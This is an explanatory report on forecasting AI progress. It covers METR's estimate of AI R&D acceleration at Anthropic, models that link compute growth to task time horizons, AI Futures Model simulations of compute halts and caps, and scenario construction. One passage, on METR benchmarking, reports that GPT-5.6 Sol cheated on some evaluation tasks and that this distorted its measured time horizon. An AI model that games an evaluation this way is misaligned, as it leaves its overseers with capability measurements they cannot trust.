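All of this assumes that AI labour is interchangeable with human labour, which is not yet true. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better technology contributes to research. It lets a developer get more AI work from each chip, and it reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. Because the tasks are complements, extra AI labour helps less while people still have to do some of the essential ones.

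### How fast AI research was going in 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

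METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a share that Tadepalli disputes. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's staff found most informative.

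Many forecasters had expected less acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before, because training compute also contributes to capability. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas case, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because improvements have been getting harder to find, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

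These numbers are weak evidence about ρ. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast at constant compute, a developer needs 6 times the labour if ρ is 0, 8 times if it is −0.2, and 11 times if it is −0.4. Staff impressions are too rough to distinguish between these multiples. If experiment compute had been constant, a 2.5-fold speedup would rule out a ρ of −1, at which extra labour can at most double the pace. But Anthropic's spending on compute was rising about fourfold a year.

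Counts of code are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. If coding was half of a researcher's job, a Cobb-Douglas calculation gives √8, or 2.8, times the research labour, which makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The true speedup is lower if AI-written code is longer or less useful.

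By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on its new model, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). In the article, the term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This is compatible with research being no faster than before, because AI could contribute a lot and still only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

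AI researchers do best on tasks where they can measure success cheaply. Their labour also replaces compute most easily on these tasks, because they can test many ideas on a small model for little money. When each test requires a large training run, they can afford only a few.

When compute is limited, a developer needs someone who can judge which few ideas deserve a run. Newsroom America notes that developers struggle to train this judgment with reinforcement learning, because nobody can quickly tell whether a choice of research direction was good. In METR's November tests, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

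### Research on a flat budget

Several kinds of research need little compute. AI systems can make training code run faster, design the software that lets a model use tools, prepare better training data, or stop unpromising experiments early. Whitfill and Wu mention that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the training time of language models by 1%. Davidson argues that only one of these approaches has to succeed for progress to continue, so the one that needs the least compute will determine how fast progress is.

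Some ways of making up for missing compute offer only limited gains, however. If a training run already uses 40% of its chips' top speed, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast, and that gain can't be repeated. Researchers running small experiments may also miss scale-dependent algorithms, which show their full value only in large runs.

The developer in the running example doubled its effective compute 3.1 times a year while spending was growing. To keep that pace on a flat budget, it needs about 2.6 doublings a year from algorithms, because better chips supply only about 0.5. Without extra AI labour, algorithms would supply about 1.1, if half of algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. AI labour therefore has to make algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast, which takes 6 to 11 times the labour for ρ between 0 and −0.4. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is already in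 that range, so AI labour could plausibly make up for the missing compute at the start of a plateau.

Keeping up the old pace is harder. For efficiency to keep doubling 2.6 times a year, research effort has to double 2.6 ÷ *r* times a year. If AI does all the research and the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute, the *r* needed depends on what happens to experiments.

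| Assumption | Doublings of research effort a year | *r* needed |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms make experiments cheaper as well | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| Experiments stay as expensive, ρ = 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Experiments stay as expensive, ρ below 0, labour already plentiful | 0.5 | 5.3 |

Ho and Whitfill's range for *r* was 1.2 to 1.9. If experiments come to need less compute, every value in that range is high enough for progress to accelerate on a flat budget. In the Cobb-Douglas case, progress could either accelerate or slow. If compute is a hard bottleneck, every value in the range is far too low, and progress slows until effective compute doubles only 1.1 to 1.4 times a year. A capability that was ten years away at the old pace would then be 22 to 29 years away, whereas it would arrive in less than ten if experiments needed less compute. Forecasters who expect a few years and those who expect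 decades therefore disagree largely about whether AI researchers can learn what they need from small experiments that use little compute.

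## Predicting time horizons from compute growth

After estimating budgets, chips and algorithms, a forecaster still has to convert those estimates into a date for some capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a rule for this. A developer's time horizon grows in proportion to its research compute, so if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the horizon halves too. Research compute here includes training runs and experiments but not the compute used to serve customers.

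### The derivation

Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute, E is experiment compute, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so AC is effective compute. Two equations connect them:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

In the first equation, the time horizon is a smooth function F of effective compute alone. The second is a standard equation for research output, introduced by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. λ is above zero because more experiments bring faster progress. β is above zero because ideas get harder to find, so each 1% gain in efficiency takes more experiment compute than the last. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck.

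The rest of the derivation concerns growth rates, measured in logarithms, so that 3.55-fold growth a year counts as ln 3.55, or 1.27. Differentiating the first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. It is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when a developer uses 1% more training compute with the same algorithms.

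Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too fast, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. So the growth rate settles at the point where the two keep pace:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

This step requires compute to grow steadily long enough for algorithms to adjust. Whitfill and colleagues think the adjustment takes only months when compute grows at its historical rate.

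They then assume that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute. Both therefore grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

The rule follows if γ is constant. METR found that time horizons grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2025. If both growth rates were constant, γ must have been constant too. F is then a power law, so each doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. The forecast assumes that this relationship holds after 2025.

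OpenAI does not publish how much compute it uses. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed its spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, then converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips the company used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. By these estimates, compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) is close to 1.

Because the rule assumes constant shares, it would miss any gain from shifting research compute toward training. Elsewhere in the paper, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research compute. With the paper's estimates of γ and λ ÷ β, raising that share to a fifth would make the horizon about 30% longer with no extra spending.

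### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, models that share algorithms but differ in training compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families in which the models differ in size but little else. They ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

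The regression fits one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explains 90.6% of the variation in time horizon that remains after accounting for those levels.

The line levels off at the top, meaning the largest models gained less from extra compute than the smaller ones did. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same collection of text, which left the largest model with too little text for its size. To correct for this, the researchers used the Chinchilla formula to calculate how well each model should predict text, then replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same level. The fit rose to 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

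Some of the bend remains, and a formula that lets the elasticity fall as compute grows fits slightly better, at 0.972. But a more flexible formula almost always fits at least as well, and two families of models are too few to decide between a straight line and a gentle curve. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, which seems right.

The time-horizon scale is another reason for doubt. If some doublings of the horizon are harder to achieve than others, as Fithian found, F cannot be the same power law over the whole range. The best models passed through the easier range below 30 minutes during the period used to fit the rule, so the rule may overstate how much compute adds to the horizon on longer tasks.

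### The forecast under OpenAI's budget

To apply the rule, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth by future compute growth. They estimated future compute growth from OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the 2029–2030 rate. On this projection, OpenAI's compute stays near its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

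AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend, and 50% reliability on one-week tasks only two years later.

Harder milestones slip more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown:

delay = doublings still needed when growth slows × (slow doubling time − fast doubling time)

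A milestone that AI reaches before the slowdown isn't delayed. The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings at the slow rate to reach the same milestone. METR finds that the two follow very similar trends, so the 80% horizon does not catch up.

The curved version of F makes the delays much longer, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability delayed by seven years instead of two. This is because each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last, and the developer has to accumulate the extra compute while compute growth is slow. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main forecast as a lower bound on the delay if returns to compute are diminishing, and as an upper bound if they are increasing.

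### A spending plateau

OpenAI's projection is for slower growth in spending, not a plateau. Whitfill and colleagues also published a web tool that converts any path of compute or spending into a path of time horizons, but the rule is simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose that compute growth drops from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the rates from Nesov's calculation of a plateau. A seven-month doubling time becomes

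7 months × (ln 3.55 ÷ ln 1.4) ≈ 26 months

Going from eight-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes 4.4 doublings. That is 2.6 years at the old rate and 9.6 years once spending levels off, because each remaining doubling takes 19 months longer. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it needs 2.3 more doublings to reach 167 hours, so the slowdown delays the 80% milestone by almost four years more than the 50% milestone.

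This is an illustration, not a forecast from the paper. Nesov's rates are for the largest system available for a single training run, while the rule uses a developer's total research compute. Growth in that total would slow more gradually because old chips would stay in use.

The calculation also assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. With λ = 1, the growth rate of A moves halfway to its new level in about seven months when compute grows 3.55-fold a year, but takes about two years when compute grows 1.4-fold a year. During this adjustment, algorithms improve faster than the rule predicts. Solving the research equation directly reduces the 9.6 years to 7.7 if λ and β are both 1, and to 6.5 if both are 0.5. Ignoring the delay was reasonable for OpenAI's projection, where compute keeps growing fast for several years, but it makes the rule too pessimistic about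 a sudden plateau.

### How much of the slowdown has evidence behind it

The Llama and Qwen test concerns only γ, the direct effect of training compute. It doesn't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiment compute grows more slowly, and that effect accounts for most of the predicted slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues' estimates can separate the two effects. The first growth equation gives the rate of algorithmic progress from γ and the growth rates of the horizon and training compute. That rate is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If algorithms kept improving at that rate after compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year, the doubling time would rise from seven months to only 11 months. The further increase to 26 months depends on the research equation.

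A paper cannot establish that equation by fitting two rising lines. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by about 1.6-fold a year. A model in which the time horizon rises with roughly the 2.5th power of headcount would fit the same trend, and it would predict no slowdown on a flat compute budget as long as OpenAI kept hiring. The data from 2018 to 2025 can't distinguish between these models because compute and headcount both grew smoothly. Forecasters need a period in which the growth of one changed and the growth of the other did not.

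In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the equation. With L for labour and *w* for its weight, it becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × (E^(1−*w*) × L^*w*)^λ

They use estimates for OpenAI of *w* = 0.67 and λ ÷ β = 0.95. If compute growth halves while staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth of the time horizon falls by about 45%, compared with 50% when labour is left out. They conclude that leaving out labour changes little, and add that hiring would probably slow along with compute growth, since both depend on the same investment.

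The correction is larger for a plateau, because the compute term shrinks much further and the labour term does not. The table shows the effect of each assumption for the same fall in compute growth, from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, and leaves out the adjustment period.

| Assumption | Doubling time | From 8-hour to 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth does not fall | 7 months | 2.6 years |
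| Algorithms keep improving 3.5-fold a year | 11 months | 4.0 years |
| Half of algorithmic progress slows with compute | 16 months | 5.7 years |
| Labour counts, and staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year | 19 months | 6.8 years |
| Only compute counts (the paper's main model) | 26 months | 9.6 years |
| Labour counts, and staff stops growing too | 31 months | 11.4 years |

The paper's main model is therefore near the pessimistic end. The experiments on scale-dependent algorithms suggest that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, which would make the wait a little under six years.

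None of these rows accounts for AI systems doing research. In the labour version of the equation, research labour would have to grow about elevenfold a year to keep the seven-month doubling time on a flat budget. No company can hire at that rate, but AI labour might grow that fast for a while, at least if it can substitute for experiments.

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly rule out runaway software progress by assuming, in their main model, that better AI does not speed up research. The model therefore holds only until AI labour starts to matter for research, which may already have happened if METR is right about the acceleration at Anthropic. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes that acceleration as ruling out the strongest bottleneck views. This goes a little too far, because Anthropic's compute is also growing. Davidson still thinks bottlenecks could appear later, and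 one would expect them when compute stops growing.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of the year. If that extrapolation is right and spending levels off around 2028, the model would stop applying before the slowdown it is meant to predict.

### The forecast and the measurements of 2026

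So far, time horizons have grown much faster than the paper's trend. That trend reaches one-month tasks in 2029, so it should reach one-week tasks, which are about two doublings shorter, in late 2027 or 2028. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra could already do one-week tasks in 2026. Other forecasters were also surprised. In January, Cotra gave only about a 20% chance that the record would exceed 40 hours by the end of the year.

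These results are evidence against strict proportionality, but they do not test the prediction that horizon growth slows when compute growth does, because the forecast had compute still growing at close to its old rate in 2026. Under strict proportionality, a developer that had been growing its research compute 3.55-fold a year would have to grow it almost twelvefold a year to cut its doubling time from seven months to about 3.6. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing fourfold a year, which with better chips means perhaps 5.6-fold growth in compute. The rule would then give a doubling time of about five months. Compute growth can therefore explain some of the acceleration at Anthropic but very little at OpenAI.

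Reinforcement learning probably accounts for part of the rest. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures of capability, all weighted toward programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools, but there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the acceleration came from a one-time expansion of reinforcement learning, the old ratio of horizon growth to compute growth could return.

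Enlarging METR's task set in January 2026 also changed the trend. Time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. The revision cannot explain a doubling time of 3.6 months, but it shows that METR's choice of tasks partly determines the constant growth rate on which the whole derivation relies.

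By mid-2026, a model's place on the forecast could depend heavily on how METR scored cheating. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes METR's attempt in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Only the last figure would put the model past the one-month milestone. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

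Errors like these matter more once spending on compute stops growing. The 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered possible changes the predicted date of a milestone by about eight months if time horizons double every seven months, but by more than two and a half years if they double every 26 months.

The headline date of 2033 is now much too late. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours at the end of November 2026, the best models would reach one-month tasks in mid-2027 if their horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. They would reach them by mid-2028 if the doubling time immediately returned to seven months and spending levelled off at the start of 2028. The rule is more useful for longer tasks. If growth slows as the rule predicts after the start of 2028, the best models would reach tasks that take a person a year, or 2,000 hours, in 2030 with a 3.6-month doubling time before the plateau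 and in 2036 with a seven-month one.

Those dates apply to tasks like METR's. Faisal cites an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for the work that OpenAI's staff give to AI, which Naam derived from the company's data. One-month tasks are more than nine doublings longer than that. With the same plateau in 2028, AI would reach them around 2034 at the faster initial pace and around 2044 at the slower one.

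## Simulating a halt in compute growth with the AI Futures Model

The proportional rule leaves out AI systems that do research. The AI Futures Model includes them, so it can estimate what happens if compute stops growing while research labour keeps growing. The model comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress. The group introduced the model in late 2025 in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

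### How the model works

The model's five inputs are training compute, experiment compute, human labour, AI labour and research taste. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. A simulation repeats the same calculation at each small time step.

1. Training compute and algorithms give effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve. AI also keeps getting more productive at tasks it can already do.
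3. Human and AI coders together supply coding labour. The tasks are strong complements, so those that only people can do hold back the total.
4. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how much experimentation the developer gets done.
5. That amount multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which improves the algorithms.

Steps 4 and 5 use the same kinds of formula as the models already described. With E for experiment compute, L for coding labour, T for taste and A for algorithmic efficiency:

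X = [α(E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X × T

The exponent of 0.5 means that 100 times as many coders count as only ten times the labour. The default ρ is −0.155, within Davidson's range of −0.2 to 0. A top researcher starts with 3.7 times the taste of a median one. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, so they contribute little at first but a lot later on.

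The group divides a simulation into three stages, though the calculation is the same throughout. The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading developer's whole coding staff. To decide where this stage ends, the group extrapolated METR's time horizons and guessed what horizon such a system would need. The second ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher, which makes human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI systems improve themselves until they reach superintelligence. The group defines this as exceeding the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

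In the third stage, better taste alone makes each doubling of research speed take less time than the last in only 38% of simulations using the parameters of Eli Lifland, who helped develop the model. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving. Some simulated explosions slow down before reaching superintelligence, and the AI developer then needs more compute to get there.

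The AI Futures Project's default forecast already assumes that growth in inputs slows somewhat. Experiment compute starts out growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold. If AI has not reached human level by 2030, they grow twofold and 1.5-fold a year by then. Both grow more slowly still in later years.

A scenario in which a developer's compute doubles each year is much milder than a spending plateau. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, that developer is still raising its spending by about 43% a year.

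### Halts in 2027 and 2029

In early 2026, during a debate about Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to ban building new AI data centres, one of the model's developers simulated a halt in compute growth. The simulations used the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, another developer, and stopped the growth of both training and experiment compute on a chosen date.

| Growth of compute | Automated Coder arrives | From the Automated Coder to superintelligence |
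|---|---|---|
| Continues as in the default forecast | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Stops at the start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| Stops at the start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

Moving the halt back by two years therefore removes about eight of the nine years of delay.

A halt stops a developer from adding compute, but the chips it already has keep running. A developer stopped in 2029 has had two more years of growth than one stopped in 2027. At two- to threefold growth a year, that gives it four to nine times as much compute, and it has only about 1.2 years of normal progress left to make.

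Algorithmic progress also responds slowly. The day after a halt, the developer can run as many experiments and find improvements as fast as it could the day before. The shortfall grows as the developer misses more compute additions and new ideas get harder to find. The developer stopped in 2029 has missed only two years of additions by March 2031, while the one stopped in 2027 has to manage without more than a decade of them.

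### The rough calculation behind the slowdown

The developer who ran the simulations also explained the result with simple arithmetic. From interviews and surveys, the group estimates that ten times the experiment compute gives about 2.5 times the research effort. A hundred times as many coders gives about twice the effort, which the developer rounded up to three times to allow for other research staff. Applying these figures to the growth of each input gives the yearly growth in research effort:

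from compute: 2.5^(log₁₀ 3) ≈ 1.55 now, and 2.5^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 1.3 by 2030

from labour: √3^(log₁₀ 2) ≈ 1.2 now, and √3^(log₁₀ 1.5) ≈ 1.1 by 2030

With middle values of 1.4 and 1.15, compute supplies

ln 1.4 ÷ (ln 1.4 + ln 1.15) ≈ 70%

of the growth. After a halt, research effort grows at only 30% of its former rate, and algorithmic progress slows toward 30% of its former rate too. Solving the research equation with these numbers shows how gradual the decline is.

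| Years after the halt | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 12 | 34% |

The average over the first 12 years is 49%, so algorithms improve at about half their old speed. If algorithms and growth in training compute had each supplied half of all progress, overall progress runs at a quarter of its old speed. Progress that would have taken three years then takes twelve, which is what the full model gives for a halt in 2027.

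The arithmetic matches the full model less closely for a halt in 2029, giving about 3.5 years from the halt to the Automated Coder instead of 2.2. The two would agree if algorithms supplied about 70% of progress by then instead of half. That is plausible, because compute growth has already slowed by 2029 in the default forecast, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* notes that in most simulations, most of the progress toward human-level AI comes from software.

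The calculation also ignores AI labour. AI coders make up for some of the missing compute, but in this model no amount of extra coding labour can raise research effort more than about 15-fold, so a fixed supply of compute eventually becomes a hard limit. The developer guessed that these two effects roughly cancel, and for a halt in 2027 they seem to, since the simple calculation's answer matches the full model's.

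The results above assume that compute stops growing, so they aren't forecasts for a spending plateau, but the same arithmetic can be redone with compute growing 1.4-fold a year. Research effort then grows at 58% of its former rate instead of 30%, and training compute at a little over a third of its former rate instead of zero. A plateau from the start of 2027 would delay the Automated Coder by about two and a half years instead of nine, to late 2032. A plateau from the start of 2029 would delay it by around five months. Even these delays are probably too long, since the installed stock of chips grows faster than yearly purchases in the first years of a plateau.

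### Changes to the model in 2026

Within months, *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) used more recent evidence to shorten the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030.

A halt delays the Automated Coder much less if the default date is earlier. If the milestone is expected in mid-2028, a developer whose compute stops growing at the start of 2027 still needs 1.5 years' worth of normal progress. By the rough arithmetic, that progress takes three to five years after a halt, so the milestone arrives between 2030 and late 2031. The 2039 date therefore depends on a default forecast that its makers have since dropped. A halt at the start of 2027 is also now purely hypothetical, because cloud companies' budgets for that year are already rising steeply.

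The August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), added two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

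The update also changed how the model treats training, which matters for any restriction on compute. In the original version, a better algorithm instantly raised the value of every training operation a developer had ever run. Now it raises the value only of later operations, because a developer has to train a model with the new algorithm to benefit from it.

The projections for compute and staff growth were unchanged from December 2025, although one author had since become more optimistic about AI companies' capital spending. To simulate a spending plateau with the model, a forecaster has to replace those projections first.

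### A cap on research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) considers what happens when a developer loses compute it already has. It proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that companies then shift compute away from capabilities research. This research includes experiments, data generation, training stronger models, and the AI agents that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

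In their example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and trains on the output of another 2% that serves customers. The cap lowers this combined 66% to 15%, which cuts research compute about 4.4-fold overnight. Research compute then grows as fast as the company's total, so if the total triples every year, research compute returns to its earlier level after 16 months. One would therefore expect a delay of about a year, because the company keeps its staff and the algorithms it has already found.

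A halt in growth doesn't reduce compute on the first day, but the shortfall relative to continued growth gets larger every year. A cap on AI R&D compute slows progress immediately, which elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider its main advantage over rules that make companies do research with older models.

The revised model gives a sense of how strong the effect is while it lasts. In the project's simulations, a company that loses nine tenths of its research compute takes about six times as long to get through the stages after the Automated Coder, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. An approximate formula explains the number. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor *k*,

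slowdown = (*k* × 10^β)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

The slowdown is larger than *k* because a company with less training compute needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find. If the difficulty of finding ideas rises very quickly, β is large and the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. Scaled down to a 4.4-fold cut, the simulated slowdown is about threefold.

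A cap may also let a company earn more and buy more chips. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company with a 20% limit, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. A spending plateau, by contrast, usually means that revenue has fallen short of expectations.

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a limit set at a constant percentage gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, before AI systems can help much with safety research. The group most wants that time at higher capability levels.

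Restrictions that leave research compute alone delay AI progress much less in this model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated this with the group's takeoff model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay ASI by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has committed to would delay it by 37 days. The effect is limited because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

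### How the assumptions differ from the time-horizon model

The time-horizon model and the AI Futures Model use the same equation for algorithmic progress, but they put different things into it.

| Assumption | Time-horizon model | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to research | experiment compute only, in the main version | experiment compute, human and AI coders, research taste |
| Better AI speeds up research | no | yes |
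| Compute needed to double the time horizon | the same factor each time | a smaller factor each time, by default |
| Growth of compute stops | growth of the time horizon fades toward zero | progress continues at about a quarter of its old speed after a halt in 2027 |

The second row matters most, because AI may already be speeding up research.

In one respect, however, the AI Futures Model appears more pessimistic about a shortage of compute than the labour version of the time-horizon model. In that version, Whitfill and colleagues give labour about two thirds of the weight and experiments one third, whereas the rough calculation for the AI Futures Model implies a little under 40% for labour. If Whitfill and colleagues' weighting is right, a halt would slow research less than the simulations suggest.

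### Measurements and guesses

The group acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and that the others are intuitive guesses. The parameters that matter most for a halt are based partly on data and partly on intuition.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 4 to 4.5 months | METR's measurements, adjusted by judgement |
| Coding uplift in mid-2026 | 2 (Kokotajlo) | staff surveys, one METR study and private estimates |
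| Research effort from ten times the experiment compute | 2.5 times | interviews and surveys |
| Taste of the best researchers relative to the median | 3.7, later 4 | judgement, informed by a small survey and a new test of AI models |
| Most that unlimited coders can add to research effort | about 15 times | opinion about a case nobody has observed; 90% interval from 2 to 201 |
| 80% time horizon of an Automated Coder | 3 years, later 1 year (Kokotajlo) | guess |
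| How much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets | varies by author | guess |

Even the measured quantities can be very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average coding uplift of 4 in April 2026, while METR's study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low. Keeping Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 4 in August puts the Automated Coder in September 2027, and an uplift of 1.04 puts it in the spring of 2030.

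The guess in the last row has an even larger effect. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this parameter alone could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It offers an alternative with 8 parameters instead of 33, on the grounds that complicated models can be too sensitive to their assumptions and are harder to understand. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* accepts much of this criticism and cites it as a reason to rely more on uplift, where the value that corresponds to an Automated Coder is less uncertain.

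The most important estimate after a plateau is that ten times the experiment compute gives a 2.5-fold gain. It comes from asking researchers what they would do with more or less of that compute. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also leaves out the possibility that a developer with vast amounts of AI labour would move to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. If developers can do that, a halt would cause a shorter delay than the simulations indicate, especially in the later stages, where compute is the tightest constraint in the model.

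## How a set of scenarios is constructed

Small changes in a forecasting model's inputs can shift its predicted dates by a decade or more, so forecasters often describe several distinct futures instead of giving one date. A scenario set is a small number of these futures, meant to cover the possibilities. In some sets, each future has a probability.

### Choices that define a set

Most recent sets describe the world in 2030. Educating Silicon instead considers how capable AI will be when spending can no longer grow, probably within 10 to 15 years of 2024. Its cost calculations put a trillion-dollar training run in 2031. The choice of endpoint affects which futures a set can describe. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the OECD, notes that AI could improve rapidly until 2027 and then stop improving. That future fits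 neither the paper's scenario of a stall near the 2025 level nor its scenario of rapid progress up to 2030.

Probabilities add up to 100% only if every possible future belongs to exactly one scenario. Detailed descriptions make this hard, because each added detail excludes the futures that lack it. One remedy is to ask which description comes closest to what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel whether slow, moderate or rapid progress would best match the world at the end of 2030, and *Introducing LEAP* reports 28% for slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects to presenting such answers as the probability of the scenario itself. A world with even less progress than the slow scenario describes would still match that scenario best.

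Forecasters must also decide how to treat funding in a set of scenarios. They can assume that it stops growing, use the date when it stops growing as a dividing line, or treat a shortage of money as one possible cause of slow progress.

### The four scenarios of February 2024

Educating Silicon sorts futures by the level AI reaches before progress stalls. The best model at the time was GPT-4.

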